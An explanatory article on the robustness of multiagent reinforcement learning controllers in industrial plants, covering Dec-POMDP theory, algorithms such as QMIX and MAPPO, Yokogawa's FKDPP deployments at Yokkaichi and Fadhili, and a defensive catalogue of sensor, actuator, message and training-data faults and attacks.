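# Robustness of multiagent deep reinforcement learning in industrial control and Industry 5.0

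## What multiagent learning control is

Multiagent deep reinforcement learning trains several neural networks by trial and error in a shared environment, so that each acts on its own information toward a common goal. In an industrial plant, the networks would work as controllers. One might set the speed of a pump and another the opening of a valve. Each controller is an *agent*, and the rule it uses to turn observations into actions is its *policy*. In plants, sensors drift, actuators stick and attackers sometimes get in. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that disturbing what a few agents observe can upset the cooperation of the whole team. Robustness is how well a team performs under such disturbances.

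### The control loop and the layers of a plant

In an ordinary control loop, a sensor measures a physical property such as pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries it out. In *closed-loop control*, the controller's outputs act on the plant directly, without a person approving each one, and the sensor measures their effect. An open loop runs on fixed settings, and in manual mode people do all the controlling.

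Large plants stack these loops in layers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The sensors and actuators, called field devices, form the bottom layer. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers, read the sensors and drive the actuators of one machine or process step. Above them, a distributed control system (DCS) runs a supervisory loop that collects data from the local controllers and sends them set points, so one loop's result can become another loop's target. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Splitting the work this way also reduces the effect of a single fault on the whole plant.

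The safety instrumented system is separate from these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one. Engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of the ordinary control system cannot impair it, though Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern designs let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device.

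In this scheme, a learned agent could replace the control rule inside a local loop. It could also send set points from a higher level to conventional controllers. The second arrangement tolerates the agent's mistakes better, because a bad action passes through a conventional loop before it reaches a motor.

### From reward to policy

A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote and tuned. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead defines a *reward*, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for the rule that gives the highest total reward.

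Suppose a controller runs a single pump that must hold a flow of 100 cubic metres per hour. Its reward each second might be the negative of the gap between actual and target flow, minus a penalty for electricity use. At a flow of 94, the reward would be −6 before the electricity penalty. An action can help or harm long after its own time step, so the algorithm maximizes the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

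Value-based methods get from reward to policy by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is then simply to take the action with the highest estimate. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, name Q-learning as the most popular of these methods. It corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

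Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for "raise the speed" is −20, the reward is −2, and the best estimate in the new state is −10. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the target for the update is −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from −20 to −11, to −19.1.

A real plant has too many states for a table of such numbers, so *deep* reinforcement learning estimates them with a neural network. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. Many of them also train a value estimate, called the critic, to judge the actions of the policy, called the actor.

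### Two pumps, one pipe

We can add a second pump, with its own learned controller, to the same pipe. Neither controller measures the total flow or the other pump's speed, yet each pump affects the other. When pump 2 speeds up, the pressure in the shared pipe rises and pump 1 delivers less water at an unchanged speed.

The standard model for such a problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralized because each agent chooses alone, and partially observable because no agent has the full state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by nine ingredients, which the pumps can illustrate:

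| Symbol | Meaning | The two pumps |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | The set of agents | The two pump controllers |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | The possible states | Flow and pressure in the pipe, both pump speeds |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | The actions open to agent $i$ | Lower, hold or raise its own pump's speed |
| $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ | The probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | How flow and pressure respond when both speeds change at once |
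| $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ | The reward, which all agents share | Minus the gap from 100 m³/h, minus electricity for both pumps |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | The observations open to agent $i$ | Its own pump's speed and outlet pressure |
| $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$ | The probability of the joint observations $\mathbf{o}$ | How far the gauges stray from the true values |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | The horizon, or number of steps | 3,600 one-second steps for an hour's run |
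| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | How much a shortfall later counts against one now |

The *joint action* $\mathbf{a}$ is the pair of actions at one time step, such as (raise, hold). A solution is a joint policy $\pi$, which consists of one policy $\pi_i$ per agent, and the best joint policy maximizes the expected discounted reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

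Each policy usually uses a history of observations and actions, because the latest reading alone may fit more than one state of the system. For example, an outlet pressure of 4 bar may occur while pump 2 is speeding up or slowing down, and only the earlier readings distinguish the two cases. Amato points out that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

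Learning in this setting is much harder than learning to run one pump, because the next state and the reward depend on the joint action, and pump 2's policy changes while pump 1's controller learns. Raising the speed at 4 bar may earn a good reward early in training and a bad one later, even though pump 1's readings are the same. There are also too many candidate policies for any practical algorithm to search them all. Even with only two possible readings, three actions and ten time steps, each agent has $3^{2^{10}}$ deterministic policies by Amato's formula, a number with 489 digits.

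### Training together, acting apart

A single central controller could choose every action for the team, but it would need fast, dependable communication with every pump, and the number of joint actions would grow exponentially with the number of pumps. Two pumps with three actions each have nine joint actions, and ten pumps have 59,049. Letting each agent learn alone avoids that growth, but each agent must then keep adapting to the others' changing behaviour.

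*Centralized training with decentralized execution* is the usual compromise. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state and the other agents' actions. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training typically takes place in a simulator, where such information is available. Once deployed, each agent has only its own observations. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the deployed policy $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ samples an action given the local observation $o_i$, while the critic in training may compute $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ from the whole state and all agents' actions. The critic is not used during execution. Amato knows of no formal definition of centralized training with decentralized execution.

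The simulator can supply the pumps' total flow to the critic, but neither policy receives that figure on site. Anything the two controllers need to coordinate must already be in their networks when the plant starts up. If one of them begins to behave incorrectly, no central component will detect it unless the plant's engineers have added one.

Three algorithms of this kind recur throughout the research.

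**QMIX** trains a value estimate $Q_i$ for each agent and a mixing network that combines them into one estimate $Q_{jt}$ for the team. The mixing network must satisfy $\partial Q_{jt} / \partial Q_i \ge 0$, so the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent's highest-valued action is therefore its part of the joint action with the highest $Q_{jt}$. Once deployed, each agent chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$ without using the mixing network.

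**MADDPG** (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent an actor that outputs one definite action, which can be continuous, such as a motor speed. During training, each actor has a critic that also takes in the other agents' actions. According to *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021), MADDPG was designed for settings that mix cooperation and competition, and it does not address credit assignment, which is working out which agent earned a shared reward.

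**MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) pairs decentralized actors with a centralized estimate of how good the overall state is. It keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which stabilizes training. Its actors output probabilities over actions, and the algorithm can add a bonus for randomness to keep them exploring.

### What Industry 5.0 adds

Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's term for an industry with purposes beyond output and profit. The Commission's policy brief *Industry 5.0* (2021) bases the idea on human-centricity, sustainability and resilience. A human-centric plant fits the technology to the worker and protects the worker's privacy and autonomy. Sustainability means reusing materials and cutting energy use and waste. Resilient production withstands disruptions and can support critical infrastructure in a crisis. In March 2026, the Commission presented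 a prototype tool that organisations can use to assess themselves against these three pillars.

Industry 4.0, the older term, was introduced in Germany in 2011 and means connected, data-driven automation. The brief describes it as mainly a technical and economic vision, whose focus shifted over ten years towards efficiency and flexibility and away from its original social and ecological principles. The brief explicitly says that Industry 5.0 is meant to complement Industry 4.0, not replace it as the number suggests. The technology may well be the same under both. A lower electricity bill could be enough to justify the two learned pump controllers under Industry 4.0, whereas Industry 5.0 would also take into account the operator's position and the plant's behaviour in a crisis.

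Of the three aims, resilience is the most directly related to robustness. The brief explains it as "a higher degree of robustness in industrial production", although control engineers treat resilience and robustness as separate properties, and its focus is more on pandemics and fragile supply chains than on faulty gauges. Human-centricity matters too, since people work beside the machines and can get hurt when a disturbed controller does something unexpected. Sustainability mostly affects what goes into the reward, such as the charge for electricity. The Commission calls the concept open and evolving, and its definition contains no threshold for testing a controller.

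### Robustness and resilience

For something measurable one has to go to the research literature. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that their field uses the two words interchangeably, and give each its own formula. Robustness is how well the team performs while a disturbance lasts:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[G(\pi, u, s_0)\big]$$

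Here $u$ is one disturbance from a chosen set, such as a gauge that reads a little high, and $G$ is the expected discounted reward from one run. The run begins in an ordinary state $s_0$, and the disturbance acts throughout. The formula averages $G$ over starting states and disturbances.

Resilience is how well the team recovers once the disturbance has ended:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[G(\pi, 0, s_u)\big]$$

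This time the run begins in the state $s_u$ where the disturbance left the plant. No disturbance acts after that, so $G$ has a 0 in place of $u$. The result is a total reward, which doesn't measure how long recovery takes. If a plant must be back within its limits in thirty seconds, its recovery time has to be measured separately.

Both formulas take averages, which can hide a rare but severe failure. If a team scores 100 when undisturbed, and of 100 equally likely disturbances 99 lower its score to 99 and one lowers it to 10, its average under disturbance is 98.11. Most research on robust learning, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, instead measures performance under the worst disturbance in the set, which amounts to replacing the average over $u$ with a minimum. The same team then scores 10. Both measures are valid, but a claim of robustness means little unless the reader knows which one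 it uses.

A team can be robust or resilient without being both, as Li and colleagues show with pairs of simulated quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. In one task, each drone had to fly to its own goal while a small, deliberately misleading error affected both drones' observations. The team was not robust, because the drones reached roughly the right places but could not hold position, and the errors gradually pushed them away. It was resilient, because when the researchers removed the error and restarted the drones from the states they had ended up in, both flew to their goals without trouble.

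In the other task the two drones shared a goal, and the disturbance consisted of more and larger obstacles. They got there anyway, with minor collisions. Restarted without the disturbance from the states they had ended up in, close to the goal, they did worse: one accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to settle. This team was robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix prints these two cases under each other's headings, so anyone who looks them up should go by the descriptions.)

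The researchers attributed the second failure to *state aliasing*. The drones' observations near the goal closely resembled ones from training but required a slightly different response, and the policy did not distinguish them. Two cases from one simulator do not show how common the problem is, but it could also occur with the pumps. Two controllers might hold the flow steady despite noisy gauges and still fail after a brief power cut. Both pumps would restart from standstill, a state that may never have come up in training, and each controller, reading low pressure, might raise its pump's speed as if the other pump were still off. A test that starts every run from normal operation would miss this failure.

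## Deciding whether a plant needs several learning controllers

The two-pump example assumed that each pump should have its own learned controller. An engineer planning a real plant could instead use ordinary PID loops, model predictive control, or one learned controller that sets both pumps. All three are generally easier to test than a team of learned controllers, so a team is worth using only if it offers something they can't.

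### The conventional options

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that a PID controller adds up to get its correction $u$. Each depends on the gap $e$ between the set point and the measurement:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term depends on the current gap, the integral term on the gap accumulated over time, and the derivative term on how fast the gap is changing. Suppose the flow has averaged 6 m³/h below its target over the past ten seconds, is still 6 m³/h below it, and is closing the gap by 1 m³/h every second. With $K_p$ = 0.5, $K_i$ = 0.02 and $K_d$ = 0.5, the correction is 3 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 3.7 percentage points of pump speed.

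An engineer can tune the three constants on site and work out from them what the controller will do. The drawback is that a basic PID loop handles one measurement and takes no account of the neighbouring loops. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, adds that PID copes poorly with frequent changes of target and with several outside disturbances at once, such as changes in the weather and in the raw material. Operators then have to work the valves by hand. (Yokogawa also sells a learned alternative, so it has an interest in this comparison.)

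Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead with a mathematical model of the plant. At every time step it solves a problem such as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left[(x_{k+1}-x^{\text{set}})^2 + \lambda\,(u_k-u_{k-1})^2\right]$$

where the model predicts each future measurement $x_{k+1}$ from the planned settings $u_k$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for abrupt changes. The controller applies only $u_0$, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. Engineers can write limits on pressure or valve travel straight into the problem. For the two pumps, the model would include each pump's effect on the other, so MPC could adjust both at once without any learning.

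In process plants, MPC is usually classed as advanced process control (APC), which sends set points to PID loops. It depends on a good model, which takes work to build. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* that a typical APC project takes seven to eight months. That includes extensive step tests, in which engineers change an input and record how the plant responds. Yokogawa lists rapid vaporization, large changes in material composition and changes to the machinery among APC's weak points.

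### What a learned controller adds

Model predictive control has to finish its calculation within each control interval. If the plant behaves unpredictably, the calculation has to cover many possible futures and, according to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), often becomes too large to solve in time. Reinforcement learning does most of the computing beforehand, so the trained policy needs very little computation in operation.

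*Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared learned controllers with model predictive control (MPC) on a simulated bioreactor and a simulated industrial process for making polyols, which are ingredients of polyurethane foam. The learned controllers needed less computation while running but performed only about as well as MPC. On this evidence, a plant whose MPC already computes its control actions in time has little to gain by replacing it. Learning also still requires modelling work, because the training simulator is itself a model of the plant.

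Engineers can also combine the approaches. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) adds a learned estimate of long-term value to MPC and tests it on a simulated reactor in which substance A turns into the desired product B, B decays into C, and some of A is lost to a by-product. The feed concentration drifts at random. The controller sets only the dilution rate, so there is nothing to divide among several agents, however difficult the chemistry. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Plantwide Control*, instead placed a neural network above ordinary PID loops in a simulated plant. The review *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) also covers a more modest use, in which learning only tunes a conventional controller.

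### Ten valves with five settings

The usual argument for several agents is that joint actions multiply, as they did with the pumps. For one controller that sets ten valves with five positions each, the number is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

Ten agents that each choose among five actions have about 9.8 million possible joint actions (5^10). A single value-based controller that keeps a separate estimate for every joint action needs an output for each, while the ten agents need only 50 outputs in total. Trying each joint action once, at one per second, would take 113 days, and the single controller would have to try them in many different states.

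This comparison slightly understates what a central controller can do, because one network can also have ten groups of five outputs, one per valve, which again makes 50. The saving comes from treating the valves separately, which does not require several controllers. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, split up the action space in a similar way for a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. Without a model of the plant, their algorithm learned a stable policy that performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller.

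A better reason for using several agents is that a central controller depends on communication. If the valves are kilometres apart or the network is unreliable, local agents can keep working from their own sensors. Separate agents also let engineers commission or retrain one section of a plant without changing the rest, although a change to one agent alters the conditions under which the others learned. If all ten valves report reliably to one control room, one learned controller with 50 outputs may well be the better choice.

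*Local control is all you need* presents a design between central and purely local control. Several local policies each observe and control one region of a plant, and they coordinate by sharing actions and passing messages. On robotic tasks and a simulated vinyl acetate plant, this design scored higher than the baselines and needed less training experience. However, it requires some of the communication that a purely local design avoids, and messages can arrive late, contain errors or be lost.

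### What is lost by splitting the decision

Suppose a tank needs water from exactly one of two inlet valves. With both closed it gets nothing, and with both open it overflows. The rewards might be:

| | Valve 2 closed | Valve 2 open |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve 1 closed** | 0 | 10 |
| **Valve 1 open** | 10 | −20 |

A controller that stores a value for each joint action needs four numbers here and can choose either of the joint actions worth 10. If each valve instead has its own score and the scores are added, so that $Q(a_1,a_2) = q_1(a_1) + q_2(a_2)$, the two diagonals of the table must have the same sum. Here they sum to 0 − 20 = −20 and 10 + 10 = 20, so no choice of scores fits. QMIX combines the agents' values more flexibly, but it also fails on this table because it has to rank valve 1's actions the same way whether valve 2 is open or closed. In this table, opening valve 1 is good when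 valve 2 is closed and bad when it is open.

A central network with separate outputs for each valve also has this problem, but it can avoid it by choosing the valve settings one after another, with each choice taking account of the earlier ones. Separate agents can't do this without communicating. In the ten-valve plant, the central network would still need only five outputs at a time.

Separate controllers can settle into fixed roles during training, with valve 1 always open and valve 2 always shut. This earns the full reward of 10 until valve 1 sticks shut. If controller 2 has no reading that reveals the fault, it keeps its valve shut and the tank runs dry. A central controller that receives both valve positions at least has the information it needs to open valve 2, provided its training included that situation. Splitting the decision can therefore make the plant more dependent on every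 controller and valve working as usual, even though no single computer runs the whole plant.

The four options compare roughly as follows:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| PID loops | Cheap, fast, easy to tune and check | Each loop works without regard to the others |
| Model predictive control | Coordinates many valves within written limits | Needs a good model and enough computing time at every step |
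| One learned controller | Coordinates many valves with little computation in use | Needs a simulator and all readings in one place; its failure affects everything it controls |
| Several learned controllers | Run on local readings; engineers can introduce them section by section | Hardest to coordinate and to test |

### Where learned control is in use

In process control, most research still takes place in simulators, but a few learned controllers, including Yokogawa's, have reached working plants. *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026) reports that Saudi Aramco also implemented a single learned agent to optimize a unit that separates natural gas liquids. The agent learned how the trade-off between output and energy use shifts with prices.

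Other uses divide more naturally among several controllers. On an electricity distribution network, solar panels can push the voltage too high at midday, and the inverters that connect them can help lower it. There may be hundreds of inverters, each with its own local measurement and each affecting the voltage at its neighbours. In production scheduling, an agent can represent a machine that picks its next job from a queue, and its choice changes the length of the queues further down the line. In a warehouse, each vehicle can be an agent, and because of congestion, each vehicle's decisions affect the others. Some warehouse teams also include people. Published multiagent research on all three uses is still mostly done in simulation.

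| Use | Who or what decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Butadiene distillation, Yokkaichi, Japan | One learned model, two valves | Operating plant since 2022 |
| Acid gas removal, Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Several learned agents | Operating plant, initial results only |
| Natural gas liquids separation, Saudi Aramco | One learned agent | Implemented, according to the company's author |
| Beer fermentation, Kyoto | A learned temperature schedule, which the brewer sets by hand | Pilot |
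| Vinyl acetate production | One policy with split actions, or several local policies | Simulation |
| Grid voltage | One agent per inverter or area | Mostly simulation |
| Production scheduling | One agent per machine or job | Mostly simulation |
| Warehouse fleets | One agent per vehicle | Mostly simulation |

### Yokogawa's distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa first used reinforcement learning in a chemical plant on one column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the column then, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Most of the process already ran automatically, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow made this hard to automate. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials,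 explains the choice of column in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. His team looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action and had useful data and a clear objective. Better control also had to make a noticeable difference to quality or energy use. The team did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked.

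The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the controller in it, and checked the controller's behaviour against past and live plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The controller began to drive the valves directly only after this period, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) still active. Operators could switch it off at any time and return to normal control.

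From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a substandard batch. It kept working over the following year as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. By the time of Sakura's talk in 2026, it had been in routine use for more than four years.

The headline saving is 40% less steam than under manual control, and a footnote limits this to the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level. The saving is large, but it doesn't apply to the whole plant or show that the learned controller would beat a well-built MPC. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff said the controller held the level within about 5% of its target, and they hoped to get that down to 2%. During the 35-day run, operators phoned to ask whether they could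 stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had never thought of.

The accounts also differ on how well the controller coped with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement presents the controller as robust because the same model could stay in use after maintenance work and modifications, and Donepudi and colleagues write that it needed no retraining. But according to Yokogawa's later customer story, a new and more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts could be true if the old model would have worked and Yokogawa improved it anyway. Anyone citing this as evidence of robustness would first need to know which version ran when.

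Four years in service is good evidence that a learned controller can handle the ordinary variation of one column. None of these accounts describes a test with false sensor readings or an attacker. Since a single model seems to set both valves, the Yokkaichi case offers little evidence about teams of controllers. Two valves with five positions each would have only 25 joint actions, so there was little reason to split the decision between controllers.

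### Several agents at Fadhili

The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is the more relevant case, because several learned agents control parts of one process together. Its acid gas removal unit takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs the two gases, steam heats the solution to drive them off, and pumps recirculate it. Too little amine leaves acid gas in the product, and too much wastes steam and electricity. Because the solution circulates, one section's settings also affect the next.

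Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that multiple coordinated agents were directly controlling this unit for its owner, Aramco. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, covering various sections in turn until the agents controlled the core process. It first trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to CENTUM VP, its integrated production control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. In the initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, ran more steadily, and needed far fewer manual interventions by operators, despite changes in ambient conditions.

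These are the supplier's own figures, and Yokogawa said at the time that a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't give the number of agents, how they coordinate, how long the measurements lasted or what earlier period they were compared with. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats the figures and also describes the evaluation as unfinished. No later or independent evaluation appears to be public. The algorithm won a trade award in 2025, but according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, the judges assessed significance, novelty and breadth of application, so the award doesn't confirm the plant results.

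Fadhili shows that a major operator was willing to let a team of learned agents run a hazardous process, at least with conventional protection in place. We would learn much more about robustness if Aramco or Yokogawa published what happened when one agent's sensor failed or one agent was switched off.

### Is FKDPP deep learning?

Both plants use an algorithm called FKDPP, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The name is short for factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, as in the title of the original conference paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). The word "kernel" matters here. A kernel method estimates the value of an action by comparing the present state with states it has stored:

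$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{i,a}\,k(s,s_i), \qquad k(s,s_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is a stored state, $w_{i,a}$ is a learned weight, and $k$ is a kernel that measures similarity. The formula shows a common type of kernel, and Yokogawa's may differ. If the state is a single pressure and $\sigma$ is 1 bar, a stored state 1 bar away has a similarity of 0.61, and one 3 bar away has a similarity of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights, but the similarity measure typically stays fixed. A deep network also learns its own features, in several layers, and usually needs far more data to do so.

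In the algorithm's name, "factorial" refers to splitting up the action space, as in the ten-valve example, and "dynamic policy programming" is a learning method that discourages large jumps from one policy to the next. A 2020 algorithm by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, largely the same research group, keeps both ideas but replaces the full kernel with a faster approximation, because comparing every new state with every stored one takes a lot of computation in a large plant.

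Donepudi and colleagues also distinguish FKDPP from deep learning. They argue that deep Q-networks, which are Q-learning with a neural network, need too many trials for process control, and report that FKDPP reached stable control of simulated distillation within about 30 learning iterations. That figure may exclude a lot of preparation. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* says that much of the time spent setting up such algorithms goes to adjusting their parameters by trial and error. Donepudi and colleagues' workflow diagram does include deep learning, but apparently for building the simulator from plant data. The published evidence therefore indicates that FKDPP is a kernel method, although public descriptions of the Fadhili agents aren't detailed enough to rule out later changes.

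Fadhili therefore probably uses multiagent reinforcement learning but not multiagent *deep* reinforcement learning, and results from one should not be applied to the other without checking. If researchers find that a 5% sensor error halves the reward of a neural-network team, we cannot draw a definite conclusion about a team of FKDPP agents. A proof method that works layer by layer through a neural network would also need replacing. Likewise, four good years at Yokkaichi are not evidence that a deep network would have done as well.

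Some weaknesses probably carry over because they come from the plant and from how control is divided between agents. A false pressure reading misleads any controller that relies on it, and two agents with separate observations can fail to coordinate whatever learning method they use. Kernel methods may also have their own problem in unfamiliar states. With the kernel above, every similarity is close to zero when the plant is far from all stored states, so the estimates for all actions shrink towards zero and the controller has little basis for choosing between them. Only tests on the actual controller can show how much this matters.

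### The other "industrial AI agents"

Many products announced in 2026 as industrial AI agents use a different technology from the agents at Fadhili, which learned from rewards in a plant simulator and output control actions. These products typically build on large language models, which learn mainly from text, and they usually output a diagnosis, a summary or a recommendation.

In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents for monitoring control systems, cybersecurity and energy use. Chemical Processing reports that the agents are meant to spot emerging problems and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions. According to TechTarget, such agents currently do more coordination than control in industry. They might check whether a spare part is in stock or decide which technician should get a job. Karthik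 Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, told Control Global that generative AI can produce recommendations for operators, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

A single company may well use both kinds. Aramco, which owns Fadhili, also runs its own language models, and Waters's *Aramco and AI* quotes an executive who says the company's AI detects anomalies and recommends responses. The distinction between AI that recommends and AI that acts is also starting to become less clear. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) reports that Aramco lets some agents act autonomously within set guardrails, which include keeping a person in the loop.

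The product's label is therefore a poor guide. TechTarget suggests asking what an agent can do without approval and what physical equipment is involved. If the agent can move a valve without approval, the engineer also needs to know which sensors it relies on and what happens to the rest of the plant when one of them gives a wrong reading.

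## Setting out which faults and attacks to prepare for

A wrong sensor reading is only one of the things that can disrupt a team of learned controllers, and an engineer cannot test for all of them. A goal like "robust to sensor errors" is also too vague to test. The engineer therefore starts by writing a list of disturbances, each described precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it in a simulator. For the two pumps, one entry might be "One pump's pressure reading is up to 0.05 bar too high or too low, for up to eight hours." If a disturbance could be deliberate, the engineer also has to state what the attacker knows about the controllers.

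### Where disturbances enter

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attack on a learned controller: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. In a team of agents, an attacker can also target the messages between them. Most of these can also go wrong without an attacker. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents more than sixty simulated tasks for testing robustness, lists causes such as sensor noise, time delays, malfunctions and differences between the simulator and the real world.

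| Where it enters | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | How to state its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | A gauge drifts or freezes | An intruder changes a reading on its way to the agent | In the unit measured, such as bar or °C |
| Actions | A valve sticks | An intruder changes a command on its way to the valve | Percentage of valve travel |
| Messages between agents | The network delays or loses them | An intruder alters them or inserts new ones | Messages affected per time step, change in each, delay in seconds |
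| Plant dynamics | A pump wears out, or the simulator was inaccurate | Someone opens a drain valve by hand | Percentage change in a property such as pump capacity |
| Training data | Old records include a faulty gauge | Someone plants false records | Share of the records |
| Rewards | An engineer enters the wrong electricity price | Someone edits the reward code | Error in the reward per time step |
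| The agent itself | A failed update leaves an old policy on one controller | An intruder replaces the policy | Number of agents, and the actions the hardware still allows |

A fault's effect depends on where it occurs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's action, while a change in the dynamics affects everything that follows. For example, if pump 1's gauge reads 0.1 bar too high but the controller chooses the same speed it would have chosen anyway, the error has no effect. A leak in the shared pipe, however, reduces the flow whatever the controllers do.

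Schott and colleagues treat a disturbed action as a change in the dynamics, because the plant no longer responds to a command in the usual way. A sticking valve can therefore be listed as either a disturbed action or a change in the dynamics, as long as it is counted only once. The other agents in a team usually observe only the effects of the disturbance. If pump 1 fails to slow down on command, pump 2's controller receives a higher pressure reading that could have several causes.

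*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) distinguishes between altering a message and inserting a new one. It studies alterations to the messages that a single agent receives, and limits the size of each change, the number of messages changed and the time steps affected. The two pump controllers exchange no messages, but their gauges may still send readings over a network that delays them.

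The reward function is not used after training, so Schott and colleagues leave it out of their account of robustness during deployment. A wrong electricity price in the reward can still do harm, because the policy learns the wrong trade-off and may then apply it for years. If engineers retrain the controllers from plant records, false readings in those records can also affect later policies.

A faulty or compromised agent can do more damage than a slightly wrong reading, because its actions need not stay close to normal. Pump 1 could run at full speed for an hour, limited only by the hardware, the interlocks and the operators. Some of Gu and colleagues' tasks can test this kind of fault, because several agents jointly control a simulated four-legged robot and one leg malfunctions.

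### Size, number of agents and duration

Suppose the list for the pumps also includes false readings of up to 0.2 bar on both gauges for up to ten minutes. In symbols, the size limit is

$$\tilde{o}_{i,t} = o_{i,t} + \delta_{i,t}, \qquad |\delta_{i,t}| \le \varepsilon$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the correct reading for agent $i$ at time $t$, $\delta_{i,t}$ is the error and $\tilde{o}_{i,t}$ is what the agent receives. With one-second steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 bar, the error affects two agents, and it lasts at most 600 steps.

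When an agent receives several numbers, the entry must also state whether ε limits each one or all of them together. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) limits the largest change to any single number, known as the L∞ norm. Standen and colleagues limit the L² distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a message of ten numbers, an L∞ limit of 0.1 lets every number change by 0.1, while an L² limit of 0.1 allows only 0.032 each if the error is spread evenly. Two papers can therefore report the same budget of 0.1 when one allows about three times as much error as the other.

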